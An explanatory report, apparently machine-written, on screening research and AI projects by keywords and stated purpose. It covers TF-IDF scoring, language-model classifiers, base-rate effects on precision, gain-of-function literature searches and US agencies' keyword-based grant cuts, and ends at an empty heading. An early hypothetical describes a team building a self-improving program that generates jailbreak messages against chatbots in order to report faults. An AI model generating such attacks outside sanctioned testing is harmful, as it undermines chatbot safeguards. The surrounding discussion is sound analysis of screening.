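# Keyword and stated-purpose screening of AI projects, and what outside verification adds

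## How screening by words and stated purpose works

Keyword and stated-purpose screening means judging a project by the words its authors use and the purpose they give for it. Research funders sort grant applications this way. Regulators and export authorities do something similar when they ask a company what a product is for or who will use it, and some drafters of treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) would separate permitted from forbidden research in much the same way. The alternative is outside verification, in which people who do not answer to the claimant check a claim using evidence the claimant does not control. Outside verification costs far more, so reviewers usually start with the description.

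Suppose a small team wants to build a program that writes messages to make chatbots break their own safety rules, keeps the messages that work, and trains on them to write better ones. The team plans to give the results to the chatbots' developers so they can fix the faults. Its grant application could truthfully say, "We will build a self-improving system that generates attacks on deployed chatbots," or "We will build an adaptive tool that measures the reliability of conversational software and reports faults to its developers." A funder whose warning terms include "attack" and "self-improving" would stop the first application and pass the second, although both describe the same project.

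### From text to decision

A keyword list is the simplest screen. Someone who knows the field lists the words and phrases that matter, and a program converts each application to lower case, removes the punctuation and looks for matches. A rule then sets whether one match is enough for a decision or several are needed. *ReviewGenie*, a system for sorting published medical research, has a filtering stage that works on the same principle, dropping every collected paper whose title and abstract lack the chosen words. The program checks only whether a string of letters is present, so a list that stops the invented team for "attack" also stops a proposal about heart attacks.

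A weighted word count refines the list by giving rare words more influence than common ones. The usual formula is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight of a word in a document = (number of times it occurs there) × log(N / n)

A word's weight in a document is the number of times it appears there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applications contain "model" and 10 contain "jailbreak", the usual term for a message that gets a chatbot to break its rules. With natural logarithms, three uses of "model" weigh 3 × log(1,000/900), or about 0.3, and three uses of "jailbreak" weigh 3 × log(1,000/10), or about 13.8. The program adds up the weights of the listed words in each application, then either flags applications whose totals exceed a threshold or ranks them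 all so that a person can read the highest-scoring ones first. Salton (1986) describes the same kind of scoring in STAIRS, an IBM search system of the period. Weighting changes the order of the applications, but one with none of the listed words still scores zero.

A language-model classifier takes more than a list of keywords as input. In a later stage of *ReviewGenie*, the program sends a language model instructions, a paper's title and abstract, and the criteria for including or excluding it, and the model returns a decision. The survey *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with keyword matching, since the models can follow a request in ordinary language and pick up relations of meaning. A good current model would probably recognise that an "adaptive tool" for finding faults in chatbots may well work by attacking them, but it would still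 be judging from the application alone.

Some classifiers have no written criteria. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes one at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity. The foundation trained three language models on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. The models classify a new proposal only by its statistical resemblance to past proposals with high or low scores. The foundation considers removing a proposal only when all three models independently place it in the bottom class.

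With a stated-purpose form, the screener asks applicants directly instead of analysing their text. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web tool for life scientists, consists of yes/no questions about the dual-use potential of a piece of research, meaning the chance that someone could turn it to harm. Its developers wanted the questions to start discussion and raise awareness. A funder who wants to use such a form to make decisions has to add a rule, for instance that any "yes" sends the application to a specialist. The decision then depends on the applicants' judgement of their own work, and the invented team could honestly answer that its purpose is defensive. It can also be unclear what happens to the answers afterwards. Three British funders (the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust) adopted review procedures in 2005 for grant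 applications with a potential for misuse, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that there was little public explanation of how such assessments were carried out in practice.

### Measured errors

Few error counts have been published for screens of this sort. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful set. It compares the results of two automatic screens with a selection committee's decisions on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India, which favoured policy-oriented research over technology-oriented research. The committee had sent 323 proposals on to peer review and rejected 636. Both screens relied mainly on the objectives stated in the proposals.

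| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals caught (of 323) | 255 | 148 |
| Selected proposals missed | 68 | 175 |
| Rejected proposals wrongly passed (of 636) | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |

Recall is the share of the cases sought that a screen catches. The keyword method caught 255 of 323, or 79%. Precision is the share of the cases a screen picks out that are of the kind sought. The keyword method picked out 370 proposals, 255 of them correctly, so its precision was 69%. The base rate is how common the cases sought are among everything screened, here 323 of 959 proposals, or 34%. A screen that passed every proposal would have perfect recall and 34% precision, so the keyword method roughly doubled the concentration of suitable proposals but missed about a fifth of them.

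Nagarajappa and colleagues care most about recall because peer reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes the screen, but they never see a good one that the screen rejects. The keyword list had by far the best recall.

The study measured how well proposals fit a funding call, not how dangerous the projects were or what they could do. Nagarajappa and colleagues also did not set out to compare the best models. They do not name the model they used, and they added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. Some of the 175 misses may therefore come from those rules rather than the model, and the paper does not separate the two. The paper calls the keyword method "TF-IDF" throughout, but the decisions were based on keyword matches, and the weights were used only to explore the data. Nagarajappa and colleagues report no trial of the finished keyword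 list on a later call, where applicants might use other words.

The committee decisions used to judge the screen are not fully reliable either. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals. If committees in India agree no better than that, some of the "errors" in the table are proposals on which a different committee would have reached the same decision as the screen.

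In 2022 the "la Caixa" Foundation tested its models by running them silently alongside the ordinary selection process. The models unanimously marked 116 of 546 proposals for removal, and experienced evaluators put 30 back. One of the marked proposals later won funding in the ordinary process, although two evaluators had also favored removing it. Its description looked quite unlike those that normally succeed in the call. When the foundation used the system in its actual selection in 2023, the models marked 98 of 493 proposals and the evaluators put back 35, more than a third.

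### When the thing sought is rare

In the Indian data, one in three proposals was of the kind the keyword list was meant to find. Dangerous projects are presumably much rarer, so a larger share of the projects flagged would be false alarms at the same error rates. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous and that a keyword list performs as the Indian one did, catching 79% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flagging 18% (115/636) of the others.

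- Of the 10 dangerous projects, the list catches about 8 and misses 2.
- Of the 9,990 harmless projects, it flags about 1,800.
- The share of flags that are right is 8 / (8 + 1,800), or about 0.4%. That is fewer than 1 in 200.

Recall is unchanged, but precision has fallen from 69% to less than 0.5%, purely because the base rate has fallen from 34% to 0.1%. For even half of the list's flags to be correct, its false alarms would have to fall from 1,800 to 8 without the loss of any correct flags.

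Lie detectors raise the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses the same proportions in its example, 10 spies among 10,000 employees of US security agencies. If a test is set to catch 80% of the spies, more than 199 out of every 200 people who fail it are innocent, even if the test is more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in the field. The report also applies one less accurate test to two groups. Someone who fails it has an 81% chance of being deceptive in a group of criminal suspects where half are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance in a group of employees where one in 1,000 is a threat.

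The council names three things that determine the number of false alarms per correct catch: the accuracy of the test, the threshold for failing it, and the base rate. The base rate matters most by far. Moving the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. Adding words to a keyword list has the same effect, since a longer list catches more dangerous projects and more harmless ones. Nobody knows the true base rate. The council could put only rough bounds on the number of spies, and there is no count of dangerous AI projects to replace the invented 10.

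### Why descriptions fail

The error rates have several causes, which call for different remedies. The most familiar is that the search words do not match the thing being sought. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured how serious this problem can be by testing STAIRS on nearly 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large company in court. The lawyers required at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and two paralegals kept revising the searches until the lawyers said in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had missed and had the lawyers judge them blind.

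Average recall was 20%, and precision was 79%. The high precision partly explains why nobody had noticed the low recall, because most of what the lawyers saw was useful and they never saw the relevant material that the search missed.

One request in Blair and Maron's study concerned an accident. People who wrote about it critically used the word "accident", while those who might have been to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". Some documents discussed only the technical cause. For another request, the searchers began with 4 key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 44 more terms and combinations that turned up relevant documents. Requiring several words at once made searches miss more relevant documents. If 70% of the relevant documents contain one word and 60% contain another, and the two occur independently, only 42% contain both. Salton replied that a better weighting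 scheme might have improved the results, which is plausible for documents that contain some of the words sought. A search term can also match too much, because one phrase can cover many things. Most of what "gain of function" covers in biology does not involve infectious microbes, according to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*.

Another problem is that authors change their words once they know the list matters. The best-documented case is company reports. In 2011 two finance scholars, Loughran and McDonald, published a dictionary of words that count as negative in a financial context, which analysts' software could then count to score a report. Companies began to avoid the words. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* lists the five whose use fell most steeply: "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late". Cao, in *How to Talk When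 a Machine Is Listening*, reports that firms with more machine readers also toned down their filings after BERT, a more capable language model, became available in 2018, and that the effect was stronger where firms needed outside finance or ran less risk of a lawsuit. Researchers have the same incentive, and some reworded the titles of their grants after US agencies began to screen for listed terms. Such rewording can be truthful, as the invented team's second sentence is.

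Missing facts are the deepest problem, because even a careful reader, who can often see through a euphemism, cannot find what the text does not contain. Some facts are missing because the writers left them out, as when the invented application omits who will receive the finished program. Others are missing because nobody knows them yet. For example, the team will learn whether the program can break the strongest chatbots only by building it. Blair and Maron ran into a version of this problem in the lawsuit, where much of the relevant material was written before the accident and so could not contain any mention of it. A better language model cannot supply missing facts, though it helps a great deal with synonyms and somewhat with euphemism.

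### The case for screening

Funders screen applications mainly because they receive so many, and software can sort thousands in the time an expert needs for one. The "la Caixa" programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year, needs about 200 outside reviewers to score them, and spends the equivalent of roughly 3% of its funding on selection. UKRI, the umbrella body for public research funding in Britain, wants to at least halve its grant processing time by 2031.

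Nagarajappa and colleagues stress another advantage of keyword lists. An official can trace a decision to the exact word that caused it, an applicant can dispute it, and the agency can correct the list. A language model will produce a justification on request, but it is much harder to check whether that justification describes how the model reached its answer.

Screening is also a reasonable way to choose which projects to examine. In the illustration above, the list flags about 1,800 of the 10,000 applications, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Someone who reads only the flagged applications saves more than four-fifths of the work and still sees most of the dangerous projects. But because only 8 of the roughly 1,800 are dangerous, a flag is almost useless for judging a single project.

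The result then depends on whether someone reads the projects the screen selects, and preferably a sample of the rest. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a call for cybersecurity research in which AI removed half the applications before any person had seen them. Estimating recall requires checking what the screen discarded, as Blair and Maron did and as the "la Caixa" Foundation did in its silent trial, so no one can estimate it under that procedure. UKRI plans a retrospective trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made.

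Human checking also has weaknesses. Evaluators at the "la Caixa" Foundation worried that they would not read a proposal neutrally once they knew an algorithm had marked it for removal. Two of them had agreed to discard a project that received funding, which suggests they were right to worry. The National Research Council described a related danger in security screening, where officials who trust an imperfect test may relax the other precautions that would have caught what it misses.

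### Declarations and outside verification

An answer on a stated-purpose form is a kind of declaration, meaning a formal statement to a funder, regulator or inspector about a project, its equipment or its use. A declaration can be inaccurate, meaning that something it states is false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something it should have included. The invented team's form might describe the fault-finding tool accurately and still omit a second version that the team means to sell to anyone who asks.

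Nuclear inspectors have worked with this distinction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calls accuracy "correctness". In a report to its board, the IAEA (2013) says it has the right and obligation to verify both correctness and completeness. Completeness became more important after a failure in Iraq. According to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme there in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspection agreements should serve to verify both.

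Checking declared nuclear material and checking for undeclared material still produce different results. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports on the 137 states that have accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's wider inspection powers. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

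*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the task for large-scale AI computing in the same way. One job is to confirm that declared uses comply with the rules, and the other is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A checker can start the first job from the declaration, but the declaration is little help with the second because it omits the uses the checker is looking for.

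Outside verification can involve document review, testing, inspection or witness evidence. In a document review, outsiders compare a claim with records, ideally ones that the claimant did not write, such as a supplier's invoices. AI companies and their assessors usually use "outside review" to mean that an independent body assesses a developer's claims using access that the developer grants. Such a body may be able to say much about whether the claims are accurate but have little means of judging whether they are complete.

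Testers assess capability directly by running the system and observing what it does. They can also check how the developer made it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running part of a model's training to confirm that the developer used the behaviour specification it declared. A test covers only the system the testers receive and the conditions they think to try.

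Inspectors visit a site and check the equipment and how people use it. They can find undeclared machines or materials, but only in places they know about and can enter.

Witnesses are people with first-hand knowledge who report independently of the organisation, such as whistleblowers, defectors and researchers who agree to an interview. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, along with interviews of AI staff by international inspectors on neutral ground. It rates both programmes as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers need no new or complex technology, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out. A witness can reveal a project that appears in no document and at no declared site. But witnesses can be mistaken or know only their own part of the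 work, so their accounts still need checking against records, tests or a visit.

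## Searching for dangerous biology by the term "gain of function"

The Indian study in the previous section measured how well a word list finds proposals that suit a funding call. Studies of the phrase "gain of function" in biology come closer to testing whether a search term finds dangerous work. US policy uses the phrase for experiments that could make germs more harmful. Researchers have counted how many papers containing the phrase describe such experiments and have looked, less systematically, at how many such experiments are called "gain of function".

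Geneticists use the phrase much more broadly, for any natural or experimental genetic change that gives an organism an ability it lacked. This includes a mutation that makes a human protein overactive and leads to cancer. The alarming sense is used mostly in policy debates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the recent scrutiny to the COVID-19 outbreak and the dispute over its origins.

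### The 2025 definition

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order signed that May, prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment falls under the definition if it seeks one of seven outcomes and could also have significant consequences for society. In outline, the outcomes are:

- making a microbe or toxin more harmful
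- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- re-creating one that is eradicated or extinct

All seven are effects, so an experiment can meet the definition whether or not anyone calls it gain of function. US policies of 2012 and 2014 used the same outcomes, but only for research with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Scientists who worked with none of the 15 didn't have to assess their experiments for those outcomes. The 2025 order covers any infectious agent or toxin, so many more scientists have to work out what their experiments might do.

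*Discerning dangerous gain of function* says that this takes a working knowledge of how the microbe causes disease, what the altered gene does and how the altered microbe would behave in a natural host. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued an *Implementation Update* telling researchers how it would terminate or suspend work under the order. The director's office then asked staff at NIH's infectious disease institute for projects that might fall under the definition. The staff listed projects, then cut the list to those they thought actually met it. An NIH statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, calls the cut inappropriate and says that the principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

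Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, reported that more than 40 awards had been suspended, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Memoli had named another 172 for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) protested that the stop-work orders covered experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. Even with a written definition, officials in the same agency disagreed about whether to stop only the projects that met it or every project that might.

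### What the phrase finds

Gene Godbold and five colleagues at two research contractors and the research organisation RAND did the count in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After they removed duplicates and very short abstracts, 20,099 papers remained.

The team sorted these abstracts with its own word lists. One held terms typical of human disease and genetics, such as "cancer" and "autosomal", and another held terms for microbes, such as "virus" and "infection". A program set aside the 14,750 abstracts that matched only the human list. That left 5,346, of which 1,042 matched only the microbe list, 1,449 matched both and 2,855 matched neither. The team checked the titles of these 5,346 by hand, along with the names of organisms and diseases that software had extracted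 from the abstracts. It then read the abstracts of the likely candidates, and sometimes the whole paper.

| Papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 20,099 |
| Checked by hand | 5,346 |
| Appeared to concern dangerous gain of function | 145 |
| Of those, reported experiments | 86 |
| Of those, did not concern drug resistance | 39 |
| Of those, judged to meet at least one of the seven criteria | 15 |

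Godbold and colleagues narrowed the 145 papers to 86 by setting aside 59 reviews, commentaries and policy recommendations. They also set aside another 47 papers on microbes' resistance to drugs.

As a screen for dangerous experiments, the phrase "gain of function" has a precision of 15 in 20,099, or about 1 in 1,340. If a funder looked only at papers that also matched the microbe list, 2,491 would remain, and more than 99% of those would be false alarms even if all 15 dangerous papers were among them. Dangerous papers may still be more common among those containing the phrase than in PubMed as a whole, since nobody knows how rare they are there.

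The figure of 15 depends on several judgements. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so setting aside the 47 resistance papers is debatable. Most of them traced resistance that had arisen naturally, but in five the researchers produced it themselves, and a strict reader might add those five to the 15. A lenient reader might go below 15, because the team judged papers by the seven outcomes and did not separately assess the consequences for society, which the order also requires. The authors acknowledge that there may also be dangerous papers among the 14,750 that nobody read. The paper is also inconsistent about which papers make up the 15. Its results include two on toxins, while its conclusion includes none on toxins and two more on bacteria. Despite these uncertainties, the phrase is a poor screen, because even if all 86 experimental papers counted as dangerous, its precision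 would be only 0.4%.

The earlier policies took their 15 pathogens and toxins from the US government's list of the most tightly controlled agents. None of the viruses or bacteria in the 15 papers is on that list, so a screener who searched for the policies' 15 names would have missed these papers too. Whether that is a serious failure depends on how harmful the experiments were, which the seven criteria alone are not enough to determine.

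### What the phrase misses

Godbold and colleagues searched for the term "gain of function" in the titles and abstracts of 62 papers in which researchers had moved a gene from one microbe into another species and shown that the second microbe gained a function that helps cause disease. Only 12 used the term. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes that screening on the keyword would miss most of the research that oversight is meant to catch. Its author discloses more than 15 years of work with several members of the Godbold team.

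The conclusion is probably right, but 12 in 62 (19%) is not a true recall figure. Measuring recall requires a fair sample of dangerous papers, chosen without regard to their wording. The 62 papers came from a collection the team has been building since 2005, partly to help screen orders for synthetic DNA. Nobody knows how many similar papers the collection lacks, or whether papers with the phrase were more likely to be included. It also covers only transfers between species, and a scientist can meet the definition without making such a transfer.

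Some of the 62 papers do not meet the definition. In these, the gene only allowed the second microbe to stick to cells or tissue, which cannot by itself make a harmless microbe cause disease. The paper counts most of the 62 as meeting the definition but does not give a number. "Most" means at least 32, so even if all 12 papers with the phrase qualify, the phrase finds at most 38% of the qualifying papers in this one collection (12 of 32). The true share could be much lower, since some of the 12 may not qualify.

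There is no sign that the other 50 research teams were hiding anything. Scientists who do this work usually name the gene and describe its effect, and some of the experiments the paper discusses date from the early 1990s, long before using the phrase "gain of function" could lose anyone a grant. Researchers now have that reason to avoid the phrase, so recall may well fall further.

### Searching for pathogen names

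A screener could search for the names of dangerous agents instead. Sharma, Singh and colleagues did this in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) with 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists publish work before peer review. They matched titles and abstracts against terms from US policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate export controls. Their published list of terms consists almost entirely of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents. The filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

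The team then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concerned dangerous research outcomes, three concerned pathogens with pandemic potential and five concerned the disclosure of sensitive technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and a paper was flagged if its average on any one criterion reached 3. The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers.

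A paper can score 3 without reporting anything dangerous. The instructions allow a 3 for "clear contextual evidence". In one worked example, a comparison of flu strains from people, cattle and mountain lions gets a 3 for enhancement, on the grounds that differences in transmission imply a potential to adapt.

Sharma and colleagues measured how consistently GPT-4.1 scored the same paper across three runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual standard is 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and reached 0.67 on eight of them, one only after rounding. Alpha was lowest for the disclosure criteria, which the team had devised for the study.

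A second model, the open-weight gpt-oss:120b, reached 0.80 on two criteria. It reached 0.67 on five according to the values printed in the paper, although a summary line gives ten. More worryingly, the two models disagreed about how dangerous the screened papers were. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 and gpt-oss:120b gave 0.19, so the number of flags must depend heavily on the choice of model. A newer model would probably be more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because it could make the same mistake three times. The study did not include a large-scale human check of how many of the 232 flags were right.

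As a control, the team had 500 random bioRxiv papers that the filter had discarded scored in the same way, along with 500 papers from a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The discarded biology papers averaged 0.020, about a tenth of the lower of the two averages for the screened papers, and the papers from the other server averaged 0.001. This is evidence in favour of keyword filters, because it suggests that a crude list of names concentrates the papers that a language model rates as worrying, and the filter cuts the reading by more than 95%.

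The control is much weaker evidence of what the filter missed, because the paper reports only the average score, not how many control papers were flagged. An average of 0.020 across 500 papers and 17 criteria means the 8,500 scores total about 170. A single score of 3 is enough to flag a paper, so anywhere from zero to 56 papers could have been flagged.

Small differences in that number matter a great deal, since the filter discarded 50,352 papers. If the model flagged all 2,361 screened papers at the same rate as the first 1,000, it would flag about 550. The number it would flag among the discarded papers depends on how common such papers are there:

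- At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 50, and the filter would have missed 8% of all the papers the model would flag.
- At 1 in 100, there would be about 500, and it would have missed nearly half.

Even if the model flagged none of the 500 control papers, a rate of 6 in 1,000 would remain plausible, which would mean about 300 missed papers. These figures also compare the filter only with the model's classification of titles and abstracts, so both would miss a dangerous detail that appears only in the methods section.

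### Judging expected effects

Reviewers can instead ask what an experiment is likely to do. RAND's September 2026 working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, recommends that federal agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain of function, which both experts and AI systems could use in reviews. Godbold and colleagues, one of whom works at the RAND centre that produced the framework, suggest pairing the seven outcomes with a catalogue of genes known to help microbes cause disease and a written description of what each gene does to a host. A reviewer could then look up the gene in a proposal, whatever the applicants call their work.

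Funders already have simpler versions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* starts with a quick screen of proposals that have already passed scientific review. A laboratory proposal needs a detailed assessment if it involves a known epidemic or pandemic pathogen, a change that experts would reasonably expect to make an agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose risk is unknown. The last criterion catches cases that no list of names can. The detailed assessment covers ten possible effects and whether a safer experiment could answer the same scientific question. The questionnaire in *Dual-Use Quickscan* lets researchers answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", and its developers advise talking to a safety adviser after any "unknown". They also warn that answering "no" to all 15 questions does not rule out a potential for misuse.

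Experts sometimes disagree about expected effects. Godbold and colleagues had three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, judge 22 papers on altered viruses. All three agreed that nine papers involved dangerous gain of function and that six did not, but they split on the other seven. Real disagreement may be greater, because the most experienced specialist wrote an assessment first and the other two said whether they agreed. One study appears twice in the published results, once as a unanimous "yes" and once as a split.

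One of the split votes was over whether to judge an experiment by its result or by what the researchers expected. The altered virus had not gained the ability in question, but the lead specialist noted that the researchers seemed to have expected it to. The vote was two to one against calling the work dangerous. A funder has to decide before there is any result, so it can judge only by what the researchers expect.

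Experiments can also turn out to be more dangerous than expected. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had made a virus that killed even immunised mice. The sociologist Brian Rappert recalls the case in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The stated purpose was true and harmless, and a reviewer would have needed unusual foresight to predict the outcome from the proposal.

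Rappert also collected figures on how rarely human reviewers raised concerns. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after 2003, only 3 went to extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified potential for misuse in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust had flagged three proposals by the end of 2006, and flagged only two applications between 2009 and early 2014, both of which it rejected on scientific grounds.

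Such low numbers could mean that dangerous research is very rare or that reviewers seldom recognise it. Rappert finds them remarkable because US spending on biodefence research had risen by billions of dollars, much of it for the kind of work most likely to cause concern. Several scientific bodies were also warning at the time that researchers knew little about how others might misuse their results. If the flagging rate in the bioRxiv study held for all the screened papers, the model would flag about 1% of everything posted, more than 25 times the rate at the Nature Publishing Group. The model may flag too much or the editors may have flagged too little, and only expert judgements on a common set of papers could show which.

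The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July to carry out the 2025 order, describes itself as a shift from lists to risk. Work that meets the definition cannot receive federal money, and work that might meet it goes to a review body of officials and specialists. "Might" means that relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of one of the seven outcomes, so a possible but highly unlikely result does not count.

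Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either group, and their institution must certify that the proposal is truthful. A deliberately false "no" can lead to up to five years' ineligibility for federal life sciences funding. If work that seemed safe turns out to meet the definition, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. The policy encourages but does not require institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. A secret programme, such as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, would not submit a statement.

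Funding agencies must look for dangerous work that applicants have failed to declare, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If the auditors pick cases at random and publish what they find, the audits could provide an estimate of how much dangerous research a screen misses, which the PubMed and bioRxiv studies lack. The policy permits random selection, but the annual public report it requires covers only the review body's recommendations to funders.

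## Keyword screening of research grants by US agencies

In 2025 US government agencies used keyword searches to find research grants on topics the Trump administration disfavoured, such as diversity, gender and climate change, and then ended many of those grants. The screening is relevant here because it was large and well documented, and because applicants knew about it and could respond. But the agencies were not looking for dangerous work, so a funder cannot learn from this case how well a word list finds danger.

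Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that University of California researchers brought in June 2025 to get their grants back. By July 2026 six agencies had signed stipulations, which are statements of fact that a party accepts so that the other side does not have to prove them. Farella Braun + Martel's *Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment and Class Certification* (2026) argues the researchers' side of the case, but it quotes these admissions by the agencies at length.

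More than 1,000 grants worth nearly $2 billion are at stake in a lawsuit, according to WTOP News' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (2026). Keyword matches account for only some of them. The administration suspended hundreds of grants at UCLA over allegations about antisemitism and transgender athletes. The lawsuit also covers 283 Energy Department grants, which the department admits it ended solely because of the political leaning of the recipients' states.

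### From a word list to a form letter

The process began with executive orders in January 2025 that directed agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the stipulations, five of the six agencies (all but the Energy Department) searched their grants for listed terms, in some cases with AI tools, to find ones to review. From these they chose grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", and then sent the researchers standard letters.

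The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences, took its terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz that accused the agency of politicising science. The list was made to classify grants for a political argument, and NSF used it to decide which grants to end. Higher Ed Dive found hundreds of terms on the list, including "ally", "historically", "institutional" and "traumatic", which are all common in writing unrelated to DEI. An NSF search tool also generated related terms.

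NIH had a shorter list that included "workforce diversity", "health equity" and "structural racism". Its internal directives first covered DEI projects and later added gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. NIH also received lists of grants from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the short-lived office that Elon Musk led in 2025. NIH told the court it was "possible" that DOGE had used AI to compile them, so NIH apparently ended some grants without knowing how DOGE had selected them.

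The five agencies accepted that they had used "general criteria" and had not assessed each grant's performance or compliance with the rules. They had not considered how far researchers had come to rely on the money, and they agreed that none of the grantees had broken the terms of a grant. A year earlier, the agencies then in the case, including NSF, had instead claimed that the decisions were individualised. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this claim in its *Order Granting Motion for PI* (2025), but found no reasoning specific to the grants in the letters. The two accounts can both be true if officials looked only at each grant's topic.

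### A yes-or-no question to ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds work in subjects such as history and literature. DOGE staff searched its grants for keywords and also submitted grants to ChatGPT, according to documents that three scholarly associations obtained by suing the agency. The website *US keywords*, which collects the keyword lists that federal bodies have used, reproduces the prompt. The question was "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and the answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters.

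This was a language-model classifier with almost no criteria. The prompt did not define DEI, and the words "at all" set a very low threshold. A history of school segregation, for example, relates to diversity in some way, whatever its author thinks of diversity programmes. A 120-character answer also leaves little room to explain whether the topic is central to a project or incidental.

In May 2026 a federal court in New York declared the mass termination of NEH grants unlawful and unconstitutional. The government's appeals were still pending that August, when the Department of Justice filed its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the California case. The New York court did not decide how many of ChatGPT's answers were right.

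### What a matched word can show

A word list should work better for topics than for dangers, because a description usually states its topic but may not mention what the work could lead to. Some of the matches did identify the topic correctly. Higher Ed Dive reports that NIH cancelled a grant at the university's Irvine campus because it contained "workforce diversity", and the project did recruit and retain minority students in science.

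Another NIH match was less informative. The agency flagged a study of gestational diabetes (diabetes that develops during pregnancy) among Asian Americans for the phrase "health equality". The phrase suggests why the researchers chose that group, but not whether the study promotes a viewpoint or simply measures how the disease affects the group.

NIH also ended a $4 million study of how reliably people take an antibiotic meant to prevent sexually transmitted infections. In its letter, NIH objected to research based on gender identity. According to Farella Braun + Martel, the study measured use of the drug among men and women and did not concern gender identity. Someone who read the application could have caught the mistake, however the study was selected. Six participants were taking the drug when funding for their safety monitoring stopped. NIH reinstated the grant in July 2025.

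The court record does not contain enough information to calculate the precision of these screens. NSF and NEH listed the grants they had ended but did not say which term had triggered each termination. The court found "equity" 238 times and "community" 111 times in the titles of terminated NSF grants. Those counts would be informative only if compared with the same counts for grants that survived, since ecologists also use the word "community".

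If the agencies' standard allows officials to presume a viewpoint because a word is present, then every match counts as correct, and precision is meaningless as a measure of the screening.

### Rewording to pass the screen

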